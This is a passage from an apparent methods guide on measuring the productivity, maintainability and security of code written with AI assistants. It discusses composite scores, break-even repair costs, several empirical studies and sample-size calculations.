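Effenberger and Pelánek (2019) found in *Measuring Students' Performance on Programming Tasks* that such choices can matter a great deal. Using data on 62,500 attempts by 3,800 students in a robot-programming game, they tried three ways of grading successful attempts as poor, good or excellent. The first was based on how often students ran their program, the second on time limits for each group of tasks, and the third on how each student's time compared with the median for the task.

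The researchers labeled 70 attempts by hand and compared the three measures with those labels. Counting runs and using time limits each agreed with the labels about 70% of the time, but the count was too lenient and the time limits were too strict. Comparing times with the median agreed only 60% of the time. It also did not show which tasks were too difficult, because half the students who solve a task are faster than the median however hard the task is.

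### The Composite Productivity Score

Companies often want a composite score for everyday work as well as for experiments. *Developing a Measurement Framework for AI Tool Productivity* (Taskinen, 2026), a master's thesis at Tampere University, proposes a Composite Productivity Score. It draws on SPACE and the DORA metrics, a widely used set of measures of how quickly and reliably teams deliver software. Users can weight each metric differently and compare the score with data on how much a team uses AI.

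The thesis recommends recording how much AI-generated code developers later have to rework. It also warns that productivity can rise at first and fall later because enthusiastic users have produced too much AI code. A company that checks its score for only one month after introducing an assistant could miss the later decline.

Taskinen demonstrates the framework on synthetic data. This can show that the software calculates and displays the score as intended, but not that the score tracks real productivity. Any relationship between rework and productivity in synthetic data comes from how the data was generated, so Taskinen recommends checking whether it also exists in practice. A company could test whether the score changes when independent evidence, such as a controlled trial, shows that productivity has changed.

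A company can adjust the weights to fit its priorities. A bank, for example, may care more about reliability than a start-up does. But companies that use different weights can't compare their scores, and a manager who changes the weights mid-year can't compare scores from before and after the change.

### How the weights change the result

The invented study shows how much the result can depend on the weights. Suppose the standard deviations across all participants are 20 percentage points for correctness, 25 minutes for time and 0.8 for satisfaction. Dividing each difference between the conditions by the matching standard deviation puts all three on a common scale.

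| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference in standard deviations, where plus favors AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 70% | 65% | −5/20 = −0.25 |
| Time | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | +20/25 = +0.80 |
| Satisfaction | 3.5 | 4.3 | +0.8/0.8 = +1.00 |

With equal weights, the composite is higher with AI by

(−0.25 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 3 = +0.52.

A researcher who considers correctness far more important might give it a weight of 0.8, and time and satisfaction 0.1 each. The difference is then

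0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.00 = −0.02.

Changing only the weights turns AI's clear advantage into a tiny disadvantage. If time and satisfaction split the remaining weight equally, AI scores lower only when correctness gets more than about 78% of the total. Reporting this threshold is more informative than reporting either composite alone, because readers can judge whether such a weight is reasonable.

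Sauro and Kindlund cite an argument that weights aren't worth much effort because weighted and unweighted scores usually correlate so highly that the choice hardly matters. This is often true when the components rise and fall together, as they did in the usability tests. It doesn't hold in the invented study, because correctness gets worse while time and satisfaction improve.

Most people don't know whether correctness deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.8, because a standard deviation has no obvious value to them. Translating the weights into minutes helps. With equal weights, 20 points of correctness count as much as 25 minutes, so a wholly failed task, at 100 points, counts as much as 125 minutes. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.1 for time, it counts as much as 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. In both cases, one point of satisfaction counts as much as about 31 minutes. A team lead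 may find it hard to choose a weight but will probably have an opinion on whether a failed task is as bad as losing two hours or two days.

### Pricing the errors

Researchers can also avoid weights altogether and estimate what the errors cost. If *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair a wholly failed task, the total time per task is

total time = *T* + (1 − *C*) · *R*.

In the invented study, this is 60 + 0.30*R* without AI and 40 + 0.35*R* with it. The two are equal when

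*R* = (60 − 40) / (0.70 − 0.65) = 400 minutes.

Using AI is therefore worse if repairing a wholly failed task takes more than 400 minutes, which is over six times the 60 minutes developers need to attempt the task without AI. A repair that long is unlikely for an internal report that someone can run again, but quite possible for a payment system in which a hidden error charges thousands of customers twice and the company has to find and refund them.

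The calculation can include other costs. If running the assistant costs $10 per task and a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the assistant costs as much as six minutes of work. The net saving falls from 20 minutes to 14, and the break-even point falls to 14/0.05 = 280 minutes.

The break-even point is also very sensitive to the difference in correctness, which a small study can't measure precisely. If AI really lowered correctness by 10 points instead of 5, the break-even point would fall from 400 minutes to 200. If AI didn't lower correctness at all, it would be the better option however long repairs took. Researchers should therefore calculate the break-even point for several plausible differences.

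The formula assumes that repair time is proportional to the share of the work that is wrong, so a program that is 90% correct takes a tenth as long to repair as one that fails completely. A single mistaken design decision can make this assumption badly wrong. It is also hard to estimate the time lost to errors that nobody finds until years later, or to code that works but is difficult to change. But a reader who disagrees with an estimate of 120 minutes can substitute another number and see how the score changes.

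Satisfaction is hard to include in a cost calculation, and METR's question about giving up salary produced only weak evidence of what AI tools are worth to people. Reporting satisfaction next to the cost is usually better than inventing a monetary value for it.

### Keeping wrong code from scoring well

When measures are averaged, a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights in the invented study, a rise of 0.8 points in satisfaction cancels a fall of 20 points in correctness. Developers who enjoy a tool that produces wrong code may then appear more productive than developers who dislike a tool that works.

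Composites for code itself can have the same fault. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) tested four language models on 85 tasks for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and combined five normalized scores:

composite quality = (correctness + simplicity + shallow nesting + style + professionalism) / 5 × 100.

Under this formula, a program that gets no marks for correctness could still get 80 points if it is simple, tidy and well presented. A fully correct program with half marks on the other four criteria would get 60.

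A minimum standard for correctness, like the blockers in FrontierCode, prevents this. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to make existing programs run faster, gives a faster program zero if its results are wrong. A correct program that runs twice as fast gets 0.5, because it saves half the original running time. The same rule would work for the time developers take to complete tasks, although the benchmark measures how fast programs run.

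Such a rule can hide how often agents break programs. On Accelerate Bench, a correct program that is no faster than the original gets zero, the same as a broken one, so anyone who wants to know how often programs break needs the failure rate as well as the score.

Before a study, experimenters can also limit how far the group's average correctness may fall with AI. In the invented study, it was 5 points lower with AI than without it. AI would therefore fail with a limit of 3 points, however much time it saved, and pass with a limit of 10. The limit is as much a judgment as a weight is, but it is easier to discuss because people who use the software can say how many more errors they would tolerate.

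### Scores that depend on the sample

A composite of *z*-scores can change even when the average results don't. If correctness in the invented study had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 20, the same 5-point loss would count as −1 instead of −0.25. The difference in BIS would go from +0.55 in AI's favor to −0.20 against it, even though the developers with AI would still be 20 minutes faster and 5 points less accurate, and their errors would do as much harm as before.

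Removing one person can have a similar effect. Rich beats Amy on BIS when George is in the group. Without George, each of them is one standard deviation better than average on one measure and one standard deviation worse on the other, so they tie.

Liesefeld and Janczyk consider this dependence unproblematic for comparing groups within one experiment, but advise against using BIS to judge a person's absolute performance, for example in recruitment. Their defense works when researchers only want to know whether one condition is better relative to the usual variation. It is less convincing when the choice between speed and correctness has practical consequences, because the size of those consequences doesn't depend on how much the participants vary. Researchers who need to compare several studies can use the standard deviations from one earlier study throughout, or measure outcomes in minutes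 and money.

### Gaming the formula

People who know how a combined score is calculated can raise it in whichever way is easiest. If a company rewards correct work per minute, developers have a reason to choose easy tasks and leave the last difficult requirement to someone else. Effenberger and Pelánek note that even showing students how often they have run their program changes how they work, which also changes the data.

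A minimum standard makes one kind of gaming harder, because developers can't make up for broken code by working faster. But it also gives them a reason to do just enough to pass. Companies can reduce that temptation by using composite scores to compare tools and leaving them out of individual performance reviews.

Researchers can game a composite as well, sometimes without meaning to. They can try several weights, or several formulas, and publish the one that gives a significant result. BIS has a weighted form,

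*w* · *z*(correctness) − (1 − *w*) · *z*(time),

and Liesefeld and Janczyk warn that trying different values of *w* until an effect appears increases the risk of a false alarm. The remedy is to publish the formula, the weights and any minimum standard before collecting data. Weights chosen in advance may still be unreasonable, but at least the researchers haven't chosen them to produce a particular answer. They can add results for other weights as long as they label them as a check.

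### Showing the components

Even a composite with sensible weights can give very different results the same score. In the invented study, AI raises the equally weighted composite by 0.52. An assistant that raised satisfaction by 1.24 points but left correctness and time unchanged would raise the composite by the same amount. A company that wants to deliver software sooner would be worse off with this second assistant, because it saves no time.

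Sauro compares a composite score to the abstract of a long paper, which summarizes details that readers can look up. Readers of a composite score can do the same only if the researchers publish the average and variation for every component. In Sauro and Kindlund's data, some users completed a task quickly and were highly satisfied but made errors that showed up only in the error measure.

Liesefeld and Janczyk ask what a composite adds if readers always have to examine the components. In an experiment, researchers can use the composite as the one planned test of whether there was an effect, then use the components to see where the effect came from. For a manager deciding whether to buy an assistant, the break-even repair cost is usually more useful, because the manager can compare it with what past failures have cost the company.

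## Testing maintainability and security

To estimate the harm that errors cause, researchers have to know which faults the code contains, but a session of an hour or two ends before most faults have harmed anyone. Suppose a participant copies a discount rule into three places and stores customers' passwords as plain text, and the code passes every test. Months later, a colleague who has to change the discount must find all three copies, and if someone steals the password file, customers are harmed. Because these problems affect other people after the session, researchers have to examine the code or get others to work on it to estimate the harm.

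### Metrics, reviewers and new developers

*Maintainability* is how easily other developers can understand and change the code later. The easiest way to estimate it is with *static metrics*, which a program calculates from the code without running it. For example, the analysis tool SonarQube counts warnings about possible faults, measures the share of duplicated lines and calculates *cognitive complexity*, a score that rises as conditions and loops are nested more deeply. The company CodeScene's CodeHealth metric starts at 10 and falls toward 1 as it detects more *code smells*, patterns that tend to make code hard to follow.

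The same code always gets the same score, but the score depends on thresholds that someone chose. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, used a stricter version of CodeHealth that flags a method with a complexity of 4 instead of 9, because it detects small differences in short exercises better. (Borg works for CodeScene.)

Averages can also mislead. CodeHealth gives large files more weight, so adding a lot of tidy code raises the average even if the difficult old files don't change. One participant in the experiment used AI as much as possible and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library, to an application of about 2,500 lines. The result had the second-highest CodeHealth among the solutions at that stage, but the next developer had far more code to search through.

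Some problems don't appear in static metrics. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) used commits, conversations with AI and interviews to identify 87 types of problem that developers attribute to AI-generated code. Reading the conversations by hand revealed faults that static analyzers can't detect, such as tests that expect the wrong result. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how well an agent could build on code written by agents and code written by people, and found that static metrics generally did not explain the differences.

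Human reviewers can judge whether a design suits the project, which no metric does well. But they disagree with one another, as METR's maintainers did, so at least two people should rate each solution. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two reviewers each accept 80% of the solutions at random, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is only (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

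Metrics and ratings both predict how hard the code will be to change. Researchers can test this directly by asking new developers to change it.

### Handing the code to someone else

Borg and colleagues did this in a preregistered experiment that ran from October 2024 to January 2025. They signed up 449 volunteers, 92% of them professional developers.

In Phase 1, participants added a feature to the search function of a Java web application for recipes. The 118 volunteers who regularly used and preferred AI assistants were assigned to work with AI, and 106 randomly chosen others to work without it. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, which left 39 written with AI and 37 without. The most common assistants were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent.

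The median time in Phase 1 was 30.7% shorter with AI. However, the study did not randomly assign participants to use AI, and the AI group contained more Java beginners, so this comparison can't isolate the assistant's effect. A statistical model that accounted for Java skill estimated a 55.9% reduction in time for habitual AI users.

Phase 2 tested maintainability. Each time a Phase 1 solution arrived, the researchers invited three new developers to extend it without AI. They assigned developers to solutions at random. Of the 225 volunteers set aside for this phase, 75 submitted a working solution. Of those, 40 started from code written with AI and 35 from code written without it.

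| Outcome in Phase 2 | Starting code written with AI | Starting code written without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage (share of lines that the tests run) | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

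None of the differences was statistically significant. Despite the 37-minute gap, individual times overlapped almost completely. If one picked a developer at random from each group, the one with the AI-assisted code would have been faster only about 54% of the time. The times were also imprecise. Almost half of the participants in the two phases took breaks, so Borg and colleagues replaced many logged times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour.

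The researchers added a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data about which effects are plausible. The analysis produces probabilities. Instead of a confidence interval, it gives a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right. The analysis focused on code by habitual AI users, where the researchers expected the largest effect.

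The data don't settle whether AI use in Phase 1 made the next developer faster, because the answer depends heavily on the prior. With a neutral prior, the probability that it did was 76%. The average estimate was 12.6% less time, with a credible interval from 46% less to 33% more. With a pessimistic prior, the probability fell to under 40%.

CodeHealth was 98% likely to be higher after a habitual user had worked with AI, and this held under all the priors. The estimated gain was only 0.10 points on a ten-point scale. Perceived productivity was 84% likely to be lower, but its credible interval was wide enough to include large effects in both directions.

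Borg and colleagues found no consistent warning signs of worse maintainability. That is a fair description, but the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. They planned to have 128 people in Phase 2, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (*d* = 0.5). With 75 people, the chance was 57% for a medium effect and 17% for a small one (*d* = 0.2), and it reached 80% only at about *d* = 0.66. The confidence interval for time includes a delay of 38 minutes, or 22% of the other group's median. Such a delay would recur each time someone changed the code.

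Randomization in Phase 2 balanced the people who changed the code, but not the people who had written it. If developers who prefer AI write clearer or messier code even without it, the comparison includes that difference. The Bayesian model adjusted for the original developers' Java skill and AI habits, but couldn't adjust for every difference between them. Also, 41 of the 75 participants shared a starting solution with at least one other person, so the experiment provided less independent evidence about the code than if each had received a different one. The experiment covered only a single change to a small application, which is too little for clutter to build up.

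### When the next maintainer is an agent

The next person to change the code may now delegate the job to an AI agent. Researchers can test maintainability at a much larger scale with agents, because they can run an agent on the same task as often as they like. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the researchers ran the agent once on the developers' earlier code and once on the agent's own earlier code.

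Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed some of those earlier tests, and the agents rarely fixed the failures.

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed every earlier test and the agent hadn't already solved the next task by accident. The difference was then 2.7 points in favor of the agents' own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The main problem was therefore broken behavior that agents carried forward, not code that was hard to extend. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical change touched one file, so poor structure had little chance to cause trouble. Human maintainers may also struggle with code that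 an agent handles easily. But the experiment gives researchers a good reason to run the old tests as well as the new ones.

### Complexity in the months after adoption

Neither kind of handover lasts long enough to show what happens when a team uses an assistant every day. For that, researchers follow whole projects and compare those that adopt AI with similar ones that don't. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*:

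effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 115 in the others, the estimated effect is 50 − 15 = 35 warnings. This estimate is correct only if warnings would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether warnings followed parallel trends in the two groups before adoption.

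*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version of this method to the code editor Cursor. It matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 projects of similar age, activity and growth. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months.

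The decline in quality lasted longer. SonarQube warnings were 30% higher on average after adoption, and cognitive complexity was 42% higher. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 18% to 44% for warnings and 27% to 57% for complexity. Both groups of projects had followed similar trends before adoption. The effects were stronger in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

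These figures are totals for each project, and larger projects tend to contain more warnings. When a further analysis accounted for the amount of code, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. He et al. therefore attribute much of the increase in warnings to faster growth in the codebase. This makes the 30% increase less serious than it first appears, but the team still has to maintain the additional code.

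The same analysis suggested that rising complexity and warnings slowed later work. But complexity rose far less than it would have needed to in order to cancel the whole gain in speed, so He and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The data can't confirm this, because the researchers identified adoption by a configuration file in the project and couldn't see who used the tool or how often.

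*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests. Most of the projects began using these agents in 2025. Code complexity rose by 35% in 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI code editors and by 43% in 117 projects that had already used them. Only the first group sped up noticeably, with 36% more commits per month, compared with 3% more in the second.

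The result for the 117 projects is weaker than it looks because their complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. Something other than those agents must have caused part of the difference. The researchers also had only 73 comparison projects for this group.

Working practices also seem to matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that quality declined less after agent adoption in projects with more mature AI practices, such as storing written instructions for the agents with the code. Teams that write such instructions may be more careful in general, so the instructions are not necessarily the reason.

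Some researchers instead measure how long AI-written lines survive before someone changes them. The results are hard to interpret, since a line may last because it's good, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) adds that the outcome can depend on how researchers track and weight lines. With the same data, code by the agent Devin could appear either to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner. Results also vary widely between projects. In one, developers later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under supervision and 93% of the human-written lines, while in another the figures were 73% and 1%. People did most of the maintenance on agent code, making almost nine in ten of the later changes.

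### Counting vulnerabilities

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Experimenters usually list the vulnerabilities that the task makes likely, then check each solution for them. They can report the average number per solution, the share of solutions with a particular vulnerability, or the share with none of those listed, called the *secure-solution rate*.

Vulnerability counts preserve more detail than the secure-solution rate, but they treat all flaws as equal. A program with three minor flaws scores worse than a program with one flaw that exposes every customer's password. The secure-solution rate avoids this problem because a program fails if it has even one serious flaw, which may be all an attacker needs. However, the rate is often at or near zero for every group, and then it can't distinguish between them. Reporting the rate for each flaw separately avoids both problems.

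Researchers also have to decide how to score programs that don't work. An unfinished login page can't leak passwords, so counting it as secure would reward failure. Most experimenters therefore score only working solutions, which can make AI assistance look worse for security than it is if it helps weaker programmers finish.

Confidence ratings measure how well developers judge the security of their own code. After the task, participants rate how secure they think their solution is, and the researchers compare the ratings with the flaws they found. Developers who wrongly believe their code is secure may release it instead of asking a specialist to check it.

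The instructions affect all these measures. To learn what developers do by habit, researchers can leave security out of the instructions. Mentioning it shows what developers can do when they try, which is probably better than their everyday work. Either choice is acceptable, but results from the two kinds of study aren't comparable. Researchers can also randomize the instruction. In an earlier experiment on password storage, Naiakshina and colleagues told half of 20 students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of a programming interface.

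### Early experiments with different results

Two experiments from 2023 are still the usual starting point, although both used versions of OpenAI's Codex, which is long obsolete. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those given an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C, and found that AI increased critical security bugs by at most 10% and made the code more correct.

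The tasks may explain the difference. Perry and colleagues chose problems in which security was the main difficulty, whereas implementing a shopping list mostly tests whether a programmer handles memory carefully. The models and participants differed too, so two studies aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered.

### The Gemini experiment

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared developers who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers recruited freelancers on Upwork, paid them $60 each and included 159 of them in the analysis, 53 per group. Everyone had to complete a Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links to websites. Participants took 144 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

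The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security but told them only that the study was about how developers program a web application. They had decided not to reveal the focus on AI or the existence of three groups after a pilot participant quit on learning that they would have to work without AI. Participants learned the study's real purpose afterwards.

Two researchers independently checked every solution for five flaws and used two automatic scanners to look for anything they had missed. Participants earned one point for each flaw they avoided. The scores cover the 138 solutions that worked.

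| Flaw | What an attacker could do | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Recover passwords from a stolen database | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | Run database commands through a form | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Trigger actions in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
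| Improper input validation | Submit data that the program can't handle safely | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

Gemini users stored passwords more safely and wrote code with fewer SQL injection vulnerabilities. Hardly anyone in any group prevented cross-site request forgery, and only four participants mentioned trying to.

Jost and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups, but the result for the paid version was close to significant. After adjusting for experience, workload and confidence in one's security skills, they estimated that paid users avoided 46% of the flaws, compared with 36% for people without AI. On its own, this comparison has a *p*-value of 0.025, which rises to 0.065 after a correction for comparing three groups. The data are therefore more consistent with a modest benefit from the paid version than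 with no effect.

Even this is uncertain because some participants are missing from the results. Of the 189 people assigned to groups, the researchers excluded 30 who broke the rules on AI, for example by using ChatGPT. After they also removed solutions that didn't work, 78% of the group without AI, 61% of the free group and 81% of the paid group remained. If the people missing from the free group were weaker programmers, its average score is too high.

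Programming experience was a clearer advantage. Each additional standard deviation of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23% according to the regression table, although the text also gives 43%. Previous security experience made no significant difference, and people who reported some scored slightly lower than those who reported none. Researchers who want balanced groups should therefore not rely only on asking participants about their security experience.

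Participants in all three groups overestimated the security of their solutions. On average, they rated it between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 but avoided only about two of the five flaws.

### Copilot and Java security interfaces

Developers rarely program encryption or login systems from scratch. They use a *security interface*, a ready-made set of functions that protects users only if the developer sets it up correctly. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, helps developers set up these interfaces correctly.

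The researchers recruited 44 professional developers on the platform Freelancer, paid each 100 Australian dollars and gave them two hours for two Java tasks. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let an application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system that grants access without revealing the user's password. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without any AI. The researchers varied the task order and which task allowed Copilot, and recorded screens to catch people who broke the rules. They told participants that their code would be judged on both correctness and security.

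Everyone worked both with and without Copilot, but nobody did the same task twice. For each task, the study therefore compares 22 people with Copilot to 22 others without it, which doesn't remove differences in skill between the two groups.

Copilot helped people produce working code. Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 people produced working code with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes, but only 10 of 22 did without it, in an average of 62 minutes.

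No solution was fully secure in either condition. Two reviewers checked the code by hand and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.97). In the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a standard. No participant's code checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could have impersonated the server. In the OAuth task, every solution lacked several recommended protections.

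A secure-solution rate of zero in both groups doesn't prove that Copilot has no effect on security. Even if 12% of developers with Copilot would solve the connection task securely, a group of 22 would contain no secure solution about 6% of the time. The rate also doesn't show how many working programs each group produced. With Copilot, twice as many people produced a working OAuth program, and all of those programs were insecure, so a company that released every working program would have released twice as many insecure ones.

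Few participants realized that their code was unsafe. In the connection task, one person with Copilot and three without it disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely. In the OAuth task, two with Copilot and five without it disagreed. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that Copilot caused the overconfidence.

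Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot, and another five mentioned it only in text copied from the instructions. The researchers later returned to 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices." It corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%, but it missed several of the OAuth flaws entirely. The problem was therefore due both to developers not asking about security and to gaps in the model's security knowledge. Current models probably have fewer of these gaps, but a new experiment would be needed to show whether developers now ask.

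### A minimum set of checks for a short study

A study with 30 participants can't measure a year of maintenance, but it can catch many faults in code that passes its tests. The first four checks below are practical for almost any study. The hours are rough estimates for 30 solutions that each took about two hours to write.

| Check | What it can reveal | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old tests and hidden new ones | Features that the change broke or never completed | A day to prepare the tests |
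| Run a static analyzer before and after the change | New warnings, complexity and duplicated code | Half a day, with free tools |
| Have two reviewers apply a short checklist without knowing who used AI | Security flaws, confusing structure, misleading tests | 20 hours, at 20 minutes per review |
| Ask participants how secure they think their code is | Misplaced confidence | One minute per participant |
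| Have a new developer make the same further change to each solution | How hard the code is to change | 75 hours of paid work, plus recruitment |

Researchers should report the static analyzer's results together with the number of lines added, so that readers can tell whether more warnings reflect worse code or just more of it. They can't leave the security check to a scanner. Mousavi and colleagues tried a respected scanner on the connection task, but it missed the relevant flaws, and they knew of no tool for the OAuth flaws. Before seeing any solutions, the researchers should write a checklist for the reviewers that names about five flaws the task makes likely. A pilot will show which flaws nearly everyone avoids or nearly everyone commits, and those flaws won't help to compare the groups.

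The handover to new developers is by far the most expensive check. The 75 hours come from 30 solutions at two and a half hours each, which is close to the medians in the experiment by Borg and colleagues. Thirty handovers would cost $1,800 at the $60 per person that Jost and colleagues paid, or $11,250 at the $150 an hour that METR paid experienced open-source developers. Researchers would need to invite about 90 people to get 30 results, because only a third of those set aside for Phase 2 submitted a working solution.

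A follow-up change that takes half an hour would reduce the work to 15 hours, but a small change may not touch the parts of the code that are hard to understand. Researchers could also have an agent make the change several times in each solution, which requires only computing time. This would measure how well agents can work with the code, and researchers could hand a few solutions to human developers to see whether they have trouble with the same ones.

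## Deciding how many participants and tasks are needed

Several of the security and maintainability experiments reported differences that were not statistically significant, but each of these studies may have been too small. Researchers can calculate before they start how large an effect must be for their study to detect it reliably. With a few dozen participants, that effect is usually much larger than the smallest one they want to detect.

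### The formula for two groups

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means they accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of finding a significant effect when none exists.

Suppose *n* people work with AI and *n* others work without it. If the researchers repeated the study with different people, the difference between the two averages would come out somewhat differently each time. The typical size of this chance variation is the *standard error*:

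standard error = *σ* · √(2/*n*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual results.

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would fall short of the threshold and miss it. To raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Since the true difference is *d* standard deviations,

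*d* · *σ* = 2.80 · *σ* · √(2/*n*).

The *σ* cancels out, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect size *d* | Conventional label | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | 393 |
| 0.5 | Medium | 63 |
| 0.8 | Large | 25 |

The exact numbers are one or two higher because a real study also has to estimate *σ* from its own data. For *d* = 0.5, for example, *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, 2021) cites Cohen's standard figure of 64 per group. Jost and colleagues also planned the Gemini experiment for a medium effect, and so arrived at 159 people for three groups.

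Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect. Raising the power from 80% to 90% changes 15.7 to about 21, so the study needs about a third more people.

### Detecting a 20% time saving

To apply the formula to task times, researchers can use logarithms. Assume that the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.8. If a typical developer takes 60 minutes, about two-thirds of developers then take between 27 and 134 minutes. A 20% saving lowers the average logarithm by 0.223, since ln 0.8 = −0.223. Therefore

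*d* = 0.223 / 0.8 = 0.279, and *n* = 15.7 / 0.279² ≈ 202.

The study needs 202 people per group, or 404 in total. Larger savings take far fewer people:

| True time saving | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 906 |
| 20% | 202 |
| 30% | 79 |
| 40% | 39 |
| 50% | 21 |
| 60% | 12 |

A study with 12 people per group can reliably detect a time saving only if it is about 60% or more. If AI saved 20% of the time, the study would have about a 10% chance of finding a significant effect, and its estimate of that effect would be too large.

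These numbers depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Detecting a 20% saving takes 114 people per group if it is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and 316 if it is 1.0. The assumption of 0.8 seems reasonable given Google's trial, whose confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.66 even after adjusting for differences such as seniority. With 93 people finishing, the trial had 80% power only for savings of about 32% or more, so it isn't surprising that its estimate of 21% was not significant after the adjustment.

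Researchers also have to decide which effect size to plan for. A sensible choice is the smallest saving that would change somebody's decision, such as whether to buy the assistant. Many use a conventional value instead, because they have no earlier data. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) mentions *d* = 0.5 as a general estimate for new technologies. In the example, that corresponds to a 33% time saving, so a researcher who picks *d* = 0.5 out of habit may not notice that the study will be too small to detect a 20% saving reliably.

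Finding out who benefits most from AI takes many more people than detecting its overall effect. Suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps junior developers more than senior ones, and half the sample is junior. The estimate of AI's effect in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference between the groups as large as a 20% overall saving would therefore take four times as many people as detecting the saving itself, about 808 per condition. For this reason, Becker and colleagues caution that their subgroup comparisons in METR's 2025 trial are only suggestive.

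### Having everyone work with and without AI

Researchers can reduce these numbers with a within-participant design, in which the analysis uses the difference between each person's two results. If the order of the conditions varies from person to person, the design is called a *crossover design*.

How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between people's results in the two conditions. The variance of the individual differences is 2*σ*²(1 − *r*), so the total number of people needed is

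*N* = *n* · (1 − *r*),

where *n* is the size of one group in the two-group study. If *r* is 0.5, the study needs about 101 people in total instead of 404.

A correlation of 0.5 is probably too optimistic. Kitchenham and colleagues calculated *r* for 35 crossover experiments in software engineering, with 930 participants, and their average estimates were all between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.25, detecting the 20% saving takes about 151 people. Most of the experiments were their own, because few other researchers share raw data, so the average may be different elsewhere.

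Kitchenham and colleagues had expected higher values, because managers commonly assume that some developers are consistently much better than others. If so, people who do well in one condition should also do well in the other. The researchers suggest that participants may have had too little training, or that the tasks were too artificial to show their skill. Two tasks may also require different knowledge, so that a person who is quick at one is slow at the other.

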